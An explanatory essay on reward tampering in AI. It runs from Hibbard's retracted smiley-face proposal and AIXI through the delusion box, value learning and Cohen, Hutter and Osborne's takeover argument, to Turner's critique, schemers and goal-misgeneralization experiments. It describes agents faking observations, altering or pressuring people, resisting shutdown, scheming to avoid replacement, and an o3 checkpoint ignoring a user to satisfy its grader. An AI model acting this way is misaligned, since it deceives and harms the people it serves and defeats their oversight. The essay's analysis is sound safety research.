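An agent that seeks a reward from an outside source can also increase that reward by taking control of the source. This is the closest thing to the general argument that Hibbard asked Yudkowsky for in 2006. It applies even if the recognizer is well trained, and the problem gets worse as the agent becomes more intelligent. Hibbard accepted the argument in September 2012 and withdrew his proposal, though he credited it to Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey.

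### AIXI

Hutter first described AIXI in March 2000, as a mathematical definition of an agent that acts as well as possible in any environment. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents it as a combination of two older theories, Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction and decision theory. Solomonoff's predictions are based on every computer program that could have produced the data so far, with more weight on shorter programs. Under decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected value.

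In the formulas below, h is the history of everything the agent has done and observed so far, a is a possible next action, and o is a possible next observation, which includes a reward r.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| action = the a with the highest V(ha) | Choose the action with the highest value, given the history. |
| V(ha) = Σₒ ξ(o given ha) × V(hao) | To value an action, average over everything the agent might observe next, weighting each observation by its probability ξ (xi). |
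| V(h) = w × r + maxₐ V(ha) | To value a history, take the latest reward, multiply it by a weight w for how far in the future it lies, and add the value of the best action after that. |
| ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−length of q) | To get the probability of a history, add up the weights of all programs q that would have produced it. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. |

Suppose two programs fit everything the kitchen machine has seen. One is 100 bits long and predicts a reward of 1 for cooking, and the other is 103 bits long and predicts 0. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so AIXI gives a reward of 1 a probability of 8/9.

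Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can work out the weights of all possible programs. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to a length l and a running time t, but it needs computing time on the order of t × 2ˡ, and 2ˡ is already about 10³⁰ for programs of 100 bits. AIXI is still useful here because it has no limits on its intelligence, so if it does something its makers would hate, Hibbard can't call that a failure of intelligence.

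Hibbard later cited page 239 of Hutter's 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, for a general problem with reinforcement learning. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) includes the problem in a list of questions about how AIXI would behave in human society: "Manipulate or threaten teacher to give more reward." Another question on the list is whether AIXI would take drugs, meaning hack its own reward system. Hutter thought it probably would not, because it would die and collect little reward in the long run, but he referred readers to a paper with the opposing view.

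According to a LessWrong wiki entry (2020), Yudkowsky had made a similar argument on a mailing list. He argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. The message apparently dates from January 2005. If so, he already had a general argument when Hibbard asked him for one, but chose to defend the smiley faces instead.

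### The delusion box

The paper Hutter referred to is Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, from the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence where Dewey also presented his case against reinforcement learners. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gives that case a more exact form. It places a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to replace any observation, including the part that carries the reward.

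Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let P be the probability, in the agent's estimation, that such a box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using one. Ring and Orseau compare the two options on assumptions that favor honesty:

- If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 when the box exists, and at worst 0 when it doesn't. This is worth at least P.
- If the agent ignores the box, it gets r̄ when the box exists, and at best 1 when it doesn't. This is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P).

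The first amount is larger than the second when

P > 1 ÷ (2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.8 honestly will therefore use the box by the time it is 83% sure the box is there. If it earns only 0.5, then 67% is enough. If a box exists, the agent can bring P as close to 1 as it likes by exploring the environment.

Ring and Orseau considered three other agents as well, because the trouble might have come from rewards in particular.

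| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, judging by its observations | Yes, to show itself that it has reached the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about the environment | No, because the box hides what it could learn |

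The goal-seeking agent is especially prone to faking its observations, because in the model a goal loses half its value with every step of delay. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and faking the observation takes one, the two options are equally valuable when the agent thinks the box has only a 1 in 512 chance of working. The problem extends beyond rewards to any agent that scores its own observations, since it can score higher by faking them.

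Ring and Orseau also answer Hutter's point about drugs. A person on drugs loses the capacity to reason, but a reinforcement learner that has fixed its reward at 1 can still think and receive information about the world. They then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In their example, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always gets a reward of 0. The agent gets 1 as long as the simpleton doesn't replace it, so it maximizes its reward by surviving. They conclude that under reasonable circumstances a reinforcement learner with a delusion box will behave like an agent whose only purpose is to survive. People who might switch it off or reprogram it are then a threat to its reward.

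Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" with "arguments", and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. The survival result covers a special case with two possible programs. But the central calculation is simple and hard to dispute for an agent that predicts its future rewards and chooses whatever brings the most. The calculation also assumes that a box exists and that the agent can find it.

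### Hibbard's retraction

An agent can use the human who gives out its rewards as a delusion box. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard admitted that the machine he had proposed in that column would get the most reward by changing people until they were easier to satisfy. By then he defined happiness as long-term life satisfaction, but this didn't solve the problem, because altered people could have that too.

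Suppose honest help earns the machine 0.8 a step, because people's lives go well but not perfectly. Altering people to be content with anything takes ten steps, during which the machine earns 0, and afterwards it earns 1 at every step. Over N steps, honest help earns 0.8N and altering people earns N − 10. Altering people wins when

N − 10 > 0.8N

which means beyond 50 steps. If the machine instead runs forever with a discount factor γ, honest help is worth 0.8 ÷ (1 − γ) and altering people is worth γ¹⁰ ÷ (1 − γ). Altering people wins when γ¹⁰ is more than 0.8, or when γ is above about 0.978.

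| Discount factor | Return from honest help | Return from altering people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 80 | 90.4 |
| 0.999 | 800 | 990 |

Hibbard wanted a patient machine, but in this example a patient machine gains by accepting ten bad steps in order to alter people. If people supervise the machine and cut its reward to 0 forever when they catch it, then at γ = 0.99 the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 88%. The penalty therefore protects people only when the machine puts its chance of success below that threshold.

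None of Hibbard's six conditions from 2006 rules this out. The machine recognizes people and their feelings perfectly, and the altered people are still human, really are satisfied, and stay satisfied for life. His first condition required the machine to keep relearning people's emotions as they change, so its recognizer would adapt to the altered people and correctly classify them as happy. Hibbard had asked for a case like this, in which a machine succeeds completely at intelligence but fails at friendliness.

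Hibbard therefore considered it the true error in his column and called the smiley-face argument "moot". If the proposal fails even with a perfect recognizer, it doesn't matter whether the recognizer would have been perfect. He did not concede the argument, however, and the note links to his old explanation of what was wrong with it.

He was right about the 2001 proposal, but whether a machine has the correct concept of a happy person still matters for any design that replaces it. Yudkowsky also deserves more credit than the note gives him. In his 2003 example, a machine uses an imaginary drug to change people so that they satisfy its values. Hibbard had replied that foresight would prevent this, but the machine alters people because it has foresight.

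### Computing utility from a model of the world

Dewey and Hibbard proposed related ways out, in which the agent computes its own utility instead of receiving a reward.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard explains the idea with his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He cares about their happiness and judges it from his mental model rather than from what he sees, so he has no wish to deceive himself about them. When he watches a film, he updates his ideas about make-believe worlds but not his beliefs about the dogs.

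His agent first learns a program q that explains its history of actions and observations. It then computes utility as

u(h) = Σ_z P(z given h and q) × u(h, z)

where each z is a possible course of events inside the model. The agent scores every course of events that could lie behind its observations and weights each score by its probability. What the agent has done is part of h. If it has covered its own camera, the model includes the cover.

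Hibbard tested this in a tiny world with a hidden variable, where the agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the variable's value. The agent can see related variables, but it also has a delusion box that lets it replace what it sees. At each step, the world has a 1% chance of departing from its usual sequence. In a simpler world where the hidden variable is a switch with a 1% chance of flipping at each step, an agent that stopped looking would guess correctly 91% of the time after ten steps and 57% of the time after a hundred. Hibbard's agent can predict that using the box would make its guesses less accurate, so it leaves the box alone. Hibbard also proved that, under some common assumptions, such an agent won't choose to change its utility function.

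Hibbard acknowledged that he had only two examples showing that some agents avoid self-delusion, and no proof for a broad class of agents. The examples depend on the world having some randomness, because an agent that has learned the rules of a fully predictable world can stop observing it without doing any worse.

A more serious problem is that designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They can't refer to a variable in a model that doesn't exist yet, so they have to describe what they mean and hope the description matches something the agent later learns. Hibbard's example is a function that returns 1 when "John Smith is healthy". The description could include text, pictures or sounds, and he assumed that somebody would supply algorithms to match it to the model.

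The smiley-face problem reappears in that assumption. In the 2001 design a recognizer matched "happy human" to faces, and in this one an algorithm matches it to structures in a world model. That match can be wrong even if the model is perfectly accurate, for instance if the description of "human" also fits mannequins. Hibbard's note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) doesn't address this. In it he dismissed a different worry, that the agent's model might be inaccurate, by arguing that an agent with a bad model will have simpler accidents first, like a man who tries to dry his hair with a pistol he mistakes for a hair dryer.

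### Learning what is valuable

Dewey's value learner, which starts out uncertain about what is valuable, deals with part of this difficulty. It scores an action as follows:

value of an action = Σₕ P(h given the action) × Σ_U P(U given h) × U(h)

For every future history h that might follow the action, the agent estimates how probable each utility function U would be given h, and how good h would be according to U. The LessWrong essay *Value learners and wireheading* explains why this prevents ordinary wireheading. When the agent imagines a future, it judges utility by applying the rule P(U given h), which specifies what each experience reveals about value, rather than by reading a number in a circuit that it could overwrite.

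The agent can still choose its experiences, however. Suppose the kitchen machine is evenly divided between two theories, that a person wants varied meals or that they want porridge. It is a mediocre cook and can achieve only 0.6 if they want variety, but it can make perfect porridge and achieve 1. Serving the wrong kind of food is worth 0. If it asks an open question and gets an honest answer, it can expect

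0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8

If the machine can pressure the person into saying "porridge", and its rule is to take the answer at face value, it can expect a reward of 1. A better rule would discount an answer produced by pressure and leave the probability that the person wants porridge at one half. The machine would then expect only 0.5 from serving porridge, so it would do better to ask honestly.

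Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, argue from this difference that Hibbard showed only that his agents don't "directly" wirehead, meaning that they don't delude themselves to increase a utility function they already have. He had not dealt with agents that shift the evidence toward utility functions that are easier to satisfy. In a footnote, they record Hibbard's objection that his model-based functions differ in spirit from the ones they analyze.

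A 2020 conference paper, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gives a condition that makes manipulation impossible. The learning process must be "uninfluenceable", meaning the agent can learn which reward function is right but can't affect which one is right. Learning then resembles ordinary Bayesian updating about a fact. The paper mentions an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and is rewarded when the user enters it correctly, which gives the algorithm an incentive to tell the user the password.

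This condition is a good target for designers, but people's values change through experience, argument and persuasion, including conversations with the agent. If the right reward function is defined by what people will want next year, an agent that talks to them can influence it.

### Asking people as they are now

*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, the 2012 paper that Hibbard said superseded his 2001 proposal, first considers a machine that predicts the future and asks each modeled person how satisfied they are at that time. Hibbard noticed that this gives the machine a motive to change what people want. He therefore had the machine model each person as they are at the start, show the modeled person the predicted future, and ask for a rating between 0 and 1.

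With the numbers from before, and a guess at how people today would rate a future in which a machine had altered everybody, the change looks like this:

| Future | Rating by the people living in it | Rating by people as they are now |
|---|---|---|
| Honest help | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Altered people | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The machine no longer gains from altering anybody. Hibbard also fixed the list of people at the start, so that the machine would not create new people who were easier to please. He then applied a function to each rating that gives more credit for raising low ratings than high ones, an aim he had described in 2001 as a mother's love.

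Someone has to build the model of these people first, which creates what Hibbard called a chicken-and-egg problem. Learning human values takes a powerful AI, but a safe AI needs to know human values already. His solution uses two machines. The first only observes, then reports the program that best explains its observations. The second uses the report to act. He proved that a finite search can find this program. A program that lists the observations would explain them perfectly, so the search can skip any program longer than that one. He also argued that the first machine can't do anything unintended, because its only action is to report and it doesn't predict the report's effects.

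The first machine has to observe how people respond to conversation, so "safe, human-level surrogate AI agents" talk to them on its behalf. Hibbard doesn't say where these agents come from. Developers would need many safe AI systems of human ability before they could start building a safe one of greater ability.

He conceded that he couldn't prove the second machine safe, that a simulated person would be picturing the future instead of living in it, and that people's values don't meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function. Another problem is that the simulated person tours only a short interval of the future. Because the machine looks for the future that will earn the highest rating, it could choose a world that looks wonderful on a short visit over one that is good to live in.

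Fixed ratings also go out of date. Hibbard thought the machine should probably update its record of people's values from time to time, and add people born since the start, but he saw a risk in letting its utility function change. If the machine's plans take the updated ratings into account, it might again benefit from altering people. If they don't, it may have a reason to keep people's values from changing, because a change would give its later self different goals.

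We lack a way to tell whether a person has learned something or been tampered with. Standard decision theory offers little help, since it usually assumes that an agent's values stay the same. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) point out this limitation and extend one of the standard frameworks, Jeffrey-Bolker, to allow for changing values.

### Tampering with the rule and tampering with its inputs

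*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when tampering becomes an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps to get something else. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to whatever it maximizes. A designer can therefore look for the dangerous chains and try to break them.

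An agent could tamper with its reward in two ways. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the rule that assigns the reward. The kitchen machine might reprogram its rule so that an empty plate counts as a meal. In tampering with the rule's input, the agent leaves the rule alone but feeds it false information, for example by holding a photograph of a smile in front of the camera.

For the first kind of tampering, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend "current-RF (reward function) optimization" in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The agent predicts the results of each plan and scores them with its current reward function. If it considers reprogramming itself and then leaving the person hungry, the new function would score this 1, but the current one scores it 0, so the agent rejects the plan. Hibbard's second design rejects altering people for the same reason. The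 remedy for the photograph is to score what the agent believes about the person instead of what the camera shows. Everitt and colleagues conclude that their design principles together can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering.

This is more useful than a general warning about reinforcement learning because it shows that the incentive to tamper comes from particular designs. But the agent must be able to predict the results of its plans and score them itself. A simpler learner repeats whatever brought high rewards. If it happens to find a way to change its reward rule, the new rule will reward it for doing so, and it will do it again. Removing the incentive to tamper also doesn't make the current rule a good one, since a machine can maximize a bad description of happiness without changing it.

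In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) proposed keeping the reward but isolating the agent from the outside world while it earns that reward. Their agent, a version of AIXI, works with a human mentor. It learns to earn at least as much reward as the mentor would, and relies on the mentor less and less. Under one formal assumption, which they tested empirically, it eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world affects its reward, so it has no reason to seek power there. The result depends on this isolation, and the agent, like AIXI, is theoretical and cannot be run.

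### Six assumptions

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent which learns its goal from rewards can't tell whether the goal is the reward signal itself or the outcome the signal represents. Suppose somebody gives the kitchen machine a high reward whenever they have eaten well. The machine can explain its rewards with a distal model, in which reward depends on the person's dinner, or a proximal model, in which reward depends on the number that reaches the machine's memory. Both models correctly predict every reward in normal operation, so ordinary experience doesn't change their relative odds.

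The machine can test the distal and proximal models by giving itself a false reading while the person is hungry. If the reward is 1, the distal model's prediction was wrong and the proximal model's was right. If the trick fails and the reward is 0, the number in memory was also 0, as the proximal model predicts, so no result can refute that model.

The test may be worthwhile even if the machine considers the proximal model unlikely. Give that model a probability of 5%, and let honest work earn 0.8 a step. If the distal model is right, the test wastes one step and costs 0.8. If the proximal model is right, the machine earns 1 instead of 0.8 at every step from then on. Over N steps the expected gain is

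0.05 × 0.2 × N − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.01N − 0.76

which is positive when N is more than 76.

Cohen and colleagues need six assumptions to get from here to a catastrophe.

| Assumption | What it adds to the argument |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about an unknown environment. | It thinks of the proximal model. |
| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally. | It runs a test when one is worthwhile. |
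| 3. It doesn't begin with a strong bias toward the distal model. | The proximal model stays in contention. |
| 4. A test costs little, according to both models. | A test is worthwhile. |
| 5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it. | It can take control of its reward. |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one if winning is possible. | People can't stop it. |

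If assumptions 1 to 4 hold, the agent wants to control its reward, and if 5 and 6 also hold, it gains that control. This harms people because the agent's interest in keeping control is unlimited. However secure its reward is, more guards and more energy could make it slightly more secure, and people need the same resources. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

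The argument relies heavily on Assumption 3, which fails for some agents. A program that has only ever seen chess positions can explain its rewards by the rules of chess. To consider the proximal model, it would have to suppose that a computer on some planet is simulating the chess. If this takes 40 extra bits to describe, AIXI's prior makes it about a trillion times less likely. But a machine that works in a real kitchen already has to model cameras, wires and people, so the proximal model takes few extra bits to describe.

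Designers have the most influence over assumption 4. In the example, an agent that cares only about the next 50 steps won't run the test. Cohen and colleagues discuss such shortsightedness along with imitating people, avoiding risk, inferring goals from people's behavior, and "quantilization", which means choosing at random among the better actions a person might take. They have concerns about all of these approaches, for instance that shortsightedness makes an agent useless for much of the long-term work people would want it to do.

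The fifth assumption is the weakest. Many things that nobody will ever do have not been proven impossible, so the lack of a proof is little evidence that an agent will manage to seize its reward. The assumption is more persuasive when combined with the sixth, since an agent far more capable than its supervisors needs to find only one route that they overlooked. Neither assumption is safe for an agent slightly more capable than people.

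The argument also requires an agent that keeps learning about its goal after deployment. A system that stops learning from rewards when its training ends can't use the test to revise its goal. Critics have also objected to the first assumption, because an agent that isn't seeking reward can be very good at forming hypotheses without forming any about where its reward comes from.

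## Does training by reward produce a system that seeks reward?

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward, because they defined it that way. Developers can't define a neural network's aims this way. They let the network act, use the rewards to adjust its weights, and find out afterwards what it does.

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that training by reward usually won't produce a system that tries to maximize reward. His slogan was "reward is not the optimization target." He had believed the opposite throughout his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

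He imagined a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the network did just before, such as recognizing a wrapper and reaching for it. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to do so. If it has come to care about trash, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to care about the button instead.

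### What a reward does to the policy

Turner was writing about policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. After an action, the simplest of them changes the network's weights by

change in weights = α × A × ∇ log π(a given s)

Here π(a given s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability fastest. The advantage A is how much more return the action brought than the policy gets on average in that situation. The learning rate α sets the step size.

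The reward affects the weights only through A, making some actions more likely and others less likely. The network doesn't have to observe the reward, predict it or have any concept of it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay that takes reward-seeking AI more seriously than Turner did, describes the same mechanism, in which basic policy gradient training reinforces an action in proportion to its return.

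Suppose the kitchen machine keeps one score for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^score. The formula then gives a simple result. On average, each try changes an action's score by α × its probability × its advantage. With α at 1, the machine might look like this:

| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Average change in score per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
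| Cook a meal | about 0.6 | 1 | +0.4 | +0.24 |
| Hand out sweets | about 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.24 |
| Hold a photograph of a smile in front of the camera | one in a billion | 10.6 | +10 | +0.00000001 |

The photograph earns by far the most, but its score rises by only one part in 100 million per try. The score for cooking rises 24 million times faster, so training teaches this machine to cook.

But if the machine did hold up the photograph once, the probability of its doing so again would rise, in this example, from one in a billion to about one in 400. A second time would make it almost certain. Real training takes much smaller steps, so it would need many more successes, but each would still raise the probability. The only protection is that the machine is so unlikely to try the photograph in the first place. In a million trials, it has a 0.1% chance of holding up the photograph at least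 once, and in a billion trials the chance is 63%.

Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms always find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner replied that these proofs assume a learner that explores thoroughly. If the proofs applied to people, everyone would end up traveling across the world for cocaine. A real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so its makers won't let it explore that thoroughly.

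### How training could still reach the photograph

Like Ring and Orseau's agent, a machine that plans can use a model of the world to predict the reward of a plan it has never carried out. It therefore doesn't need to try the photograph first.

Turner restricted his original argument to policy gradient methods without such a model, and he agreed that AIXI would seize its reward. His critics think this restriction excludes most of the interesting cases. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post that asks for proofs or experiments on the question, reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. People plan, at least for important decisions, and any machine capable enough to be dangerous probably will too.

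But planning isn't sufficient either, because a system can plan for something other than reward. A robot, for example, can plan how to get more trash into the can. Even a machine that plans for reward may have what Cohen, Hutter and Osborne call the distal model, in which reward depends on the person's dinner. It would then expect no reward from the photograph.

Generalization can also make the machine more likely to use the photograph, even if it has never used it before. The table gives each action its own score, but a neural network uses the same weights for many actions. Suppose one weight represents a general tendency to get reward from the camera, and it contributes equally to the scores for holding up the photograph and telling the person to smile. If the machine tells people to smile 5% of the time, with an advantage of 1, each try raises the shared weight by 0.05 on average. The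 photograph's score rises with it, five million times faster than before.

Turner's argument also depended on what a network can think about when reinforcement learning begins. He asked why a robot that works in a blue room would learn to value reward any more than blue walls. A robot that knows nothing about its training is unlikely to start with either aim. But before a language model receives its first reward, it has read about rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat. It can already reason that a certain answer will score well, and training can strengthen that reasoning when the answer scores well. Turner later accepted this and said he hadn't understood language models well enough in 2022. He came to consider reward-seeking more likely, but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a model that reliably puts its reward signal ahead of its task and tries to tamper with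 that signal.

### Four motives with the same record

Training depends only on the rewards a system earns, and several quite different motives can earn the same rewards. Suppose the kitchen machine was trained with hungry people and a camera it couldn't fool, but now works for somebody with no appetite, in a kitchen where the photograph would fool the camera.

| What the machine pursues | Why it earned high rewards in training | What it does in the new kitchen |
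|---|---|---|
| The intended goal, a well-fed person | The people ate well | Puts the food away for later |
| A correlate of the goal, such as empty plates | People who eat well empty their plates | Scrapes the food into the bin |
| Reward itself | People who had eaten well smiled at the camera | Holds up the photograph |
| Something else, such as running every kitchen in the city | Owners keep machines that behave well | Behaves well for as long as people can replace it |

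AI safety researchers call the last machine a schemer. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes schemers as quite a bit scarier than systems that seek reward on the current episode, the stretch of activity that training rewards as a unit. A system that cares only about the current episode has no reason to pursue a plan whose benefits come after the episode ends, although this is less comforting if the episode is very long. Real systems may also mix these motives. Carlsmith describes a model that mostly follows its curiosity in training, because this happens to get enough reward, and pretends to be aligned only when a test makes it worthwhile.

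In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to reason about which motive training will produce. Their behavioral selection model treats motives as competitors. A motive influences the finished system if the actions it causes in training lead training to keep it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, lists three kinds of motive that do as well as possible by this standard:

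- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something closely tied to selection, such as reward.
- Schemers want to be selected because it will help them achieve something else later.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims, such as flattering the user or writing the expected test answers into a program, which together happen to earn the most reward.

This list omits the intended goal, that people be well fed, because it does as well in training as the other goals if and only if the reward is accurate. If the camera scores someone who has eaten well at 0.8 and someone the machine has merely flattered at 0.85, training favors a machine that flatters.

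Turner had already objected to the simplest argument from selection. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he drew a comparison with evolution, but he also pointed out that training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward, such as clean floors or full trash cans, so selection alone can't single out reward. The behavioral selection model is consistent with this point, since it implies only that the three kinds of motive do equally well. Predicting which one training will produce also requires what Redwood Research calls "implicit priors", meaning whatever makes some motives easier for training to produce than others. Yudkowsky's 15 labeled pictures similarly left more than one possibility open, and only the learner's prior could determine which one it learned.

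The arguments about these priors are fairly speculative. A single aim such as "get a high reward" applies to every task, so every task can strengthen it, while a task strengthens only the parts of a kludge that it uses. A schemer also has a single aim that applies to every task, but it has to work out each time that good behavior serves its distant goal. That conclusion never changes during training, so the extra reasoning may disappear and leave a simple reward-seeker. However, a machine that aims to "score well" still has to learn what earns reward in each kind of task, and once it has learned that, the general aim may add nothing.

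In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode*, Anders judged that reinforcement learning most likely favors systems that seek reward within the current episode. A longer-term reward-seeker could still emerge from training before reinforcement learning and persist if the pressure against it is weak. It could also behave well to stop training from changing its goal, which Anders considered moderately likely.

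Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to catch a machine that wants reward now. Developers put the AI in a sealed container and truthfully offer it full control of its own reward. A pure reward-seeker should set the reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to deploy it, because it doesn't care what happens afterwards. A schemer, which cares about what happens after the test, would leave the reward alone. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and training against bad results may teach it to disbelieve the offer. Such training could also favor an "influence-seeker", which gives up reward whenever this helps it stay in use.

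The behavioral selection model leaves out a good deal. According to the follow-up post, it ignores how an AI might change its own motives by reflecting on them, which could turn out to be the main influence on those motives. Culture also shapes much of what motivates people, and selection on their ancestors' behavior doesn't explain this.

### The agent that ran past the coin

By then, experimenters had produced the second kind of machine many times. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

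Langosco and colleagues' best-known agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and the coin was always at the far right. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

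The reward function was correct in all of these levels, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards. When the experimenters put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it.

How often the agent collects the coin is a poor guide to what it is pursuing, because the coin is often on its path anyway. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from better skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever with the coin visible behind it.

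Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's two parts, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave high values to places near the end wall, and across 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that maximized its own estimate of future reward would have stopped there. In all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

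This is good evidence for Turner's view of policy gradient training. The agent contained a part that predicted reward, but its actions didn't aim at what that part gave a high value. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This consistently improved their performance, but methods that relied on the agents' internal state asked for help only after the agents had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin at all, in which case the agents couldn't have had the coin as a goal.

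In other games, Langosco and colleagues found different mistaken goals. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for each chest it opened. Opening a chest used up a key. When they put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, although half of them were useless. Another agent learned to go to a yellow diagonal line in a maze. It then chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. It is hard to call that a mistake, since nothing in its training determined whether color or shape mattered.

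### Agents that could see their rewards

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an example that bears more directly on reward. An agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know in advance. It received a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often went first, and the agent learned to follow it.

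The experimenters then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent had learned to imitate its partner, so it followed the new one too. It was penalized repeatedly and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. An agent that sought reward, and was clever enough to use this information, would have stopped following and started exploring.

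Three of their other examples show how ordinary the problem is:

| System | What training rewarded or showed | What changed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that collects apples and avoids monsters | Rounds of 25 steps, with monsters almost always present | Rounds of 200 steps, in which it often destroyed all the monsters | Kept collecting shields at the expense of apples |
| Agent that chops trees | Chopping trees, which regrow faster when more are left | It became good at chopping | Cut down nearly all the trees, then earned almost nothing for a long time |
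| Gopher, a language model | Ten examples of sums with two unknown numbers, whose values it had to ask for | A sum with no unknowns | Asked "What's 6?" before answering |

The Gopher example involved no reinforcement learning. Training on examples, like training by reward, can fail to determine which goal a system learns, so a designer doesn't avoid the problem by giving up rewards.

Shah and colleagues also imagined two very capable AI systems, one that does what its designers intended and one that wants something else but knows that they will shut it down if it misbehaves. Both behave perfectly in training, so even a flawless reward doesn't determine which the designers get. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their experimental examples to go wrong, so the results are weak evidence of how often training goes wrong by itself.

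*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to show that power-seeking is probable, not just possible. It defines the "training-compatible goal set", which contains all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assumes that the agent learns one of them. It then proves that the agent will probably avoid shutting down in a new situation where it has the choice.

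A simplified case shows how such a result can arise. Suppose training doesn't determine how an agent ranks four possible outcomes, one of which is being shut down, and each is equally likely to be its favorite. The agent will then prefer to keep running three times out of four. But this probability depends on how likely training is to produce each goal. If training mostly produces agents that like to stop when told, the probability will be much lower. In the CoinRun experiments, training produced a strong preference for going right, which nobody could have inferred from the rewards.

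These game-playing agents show that training by reward doesn't automatically produce an agent that seeks reward. But none of them could have had the idea of tricking a grader, so they don't show what happens in a system that knows what a grader is.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Language models have information about reward, and some of them reason about it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. The training run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these copies are not the model that OpenAI released. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but the accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A copy from late in training explicitly decided to ignore the user.

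Such remarks are hard to interpret. A model may write "reward" when it means doing the task well, and it may act on a belief about its grader without mentioning that belief. It may also recognize that the conflict between user and grader is a test, and side with the user because it expects a higher score for doing so. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research therefore changed what the models believed and measured their behavior.

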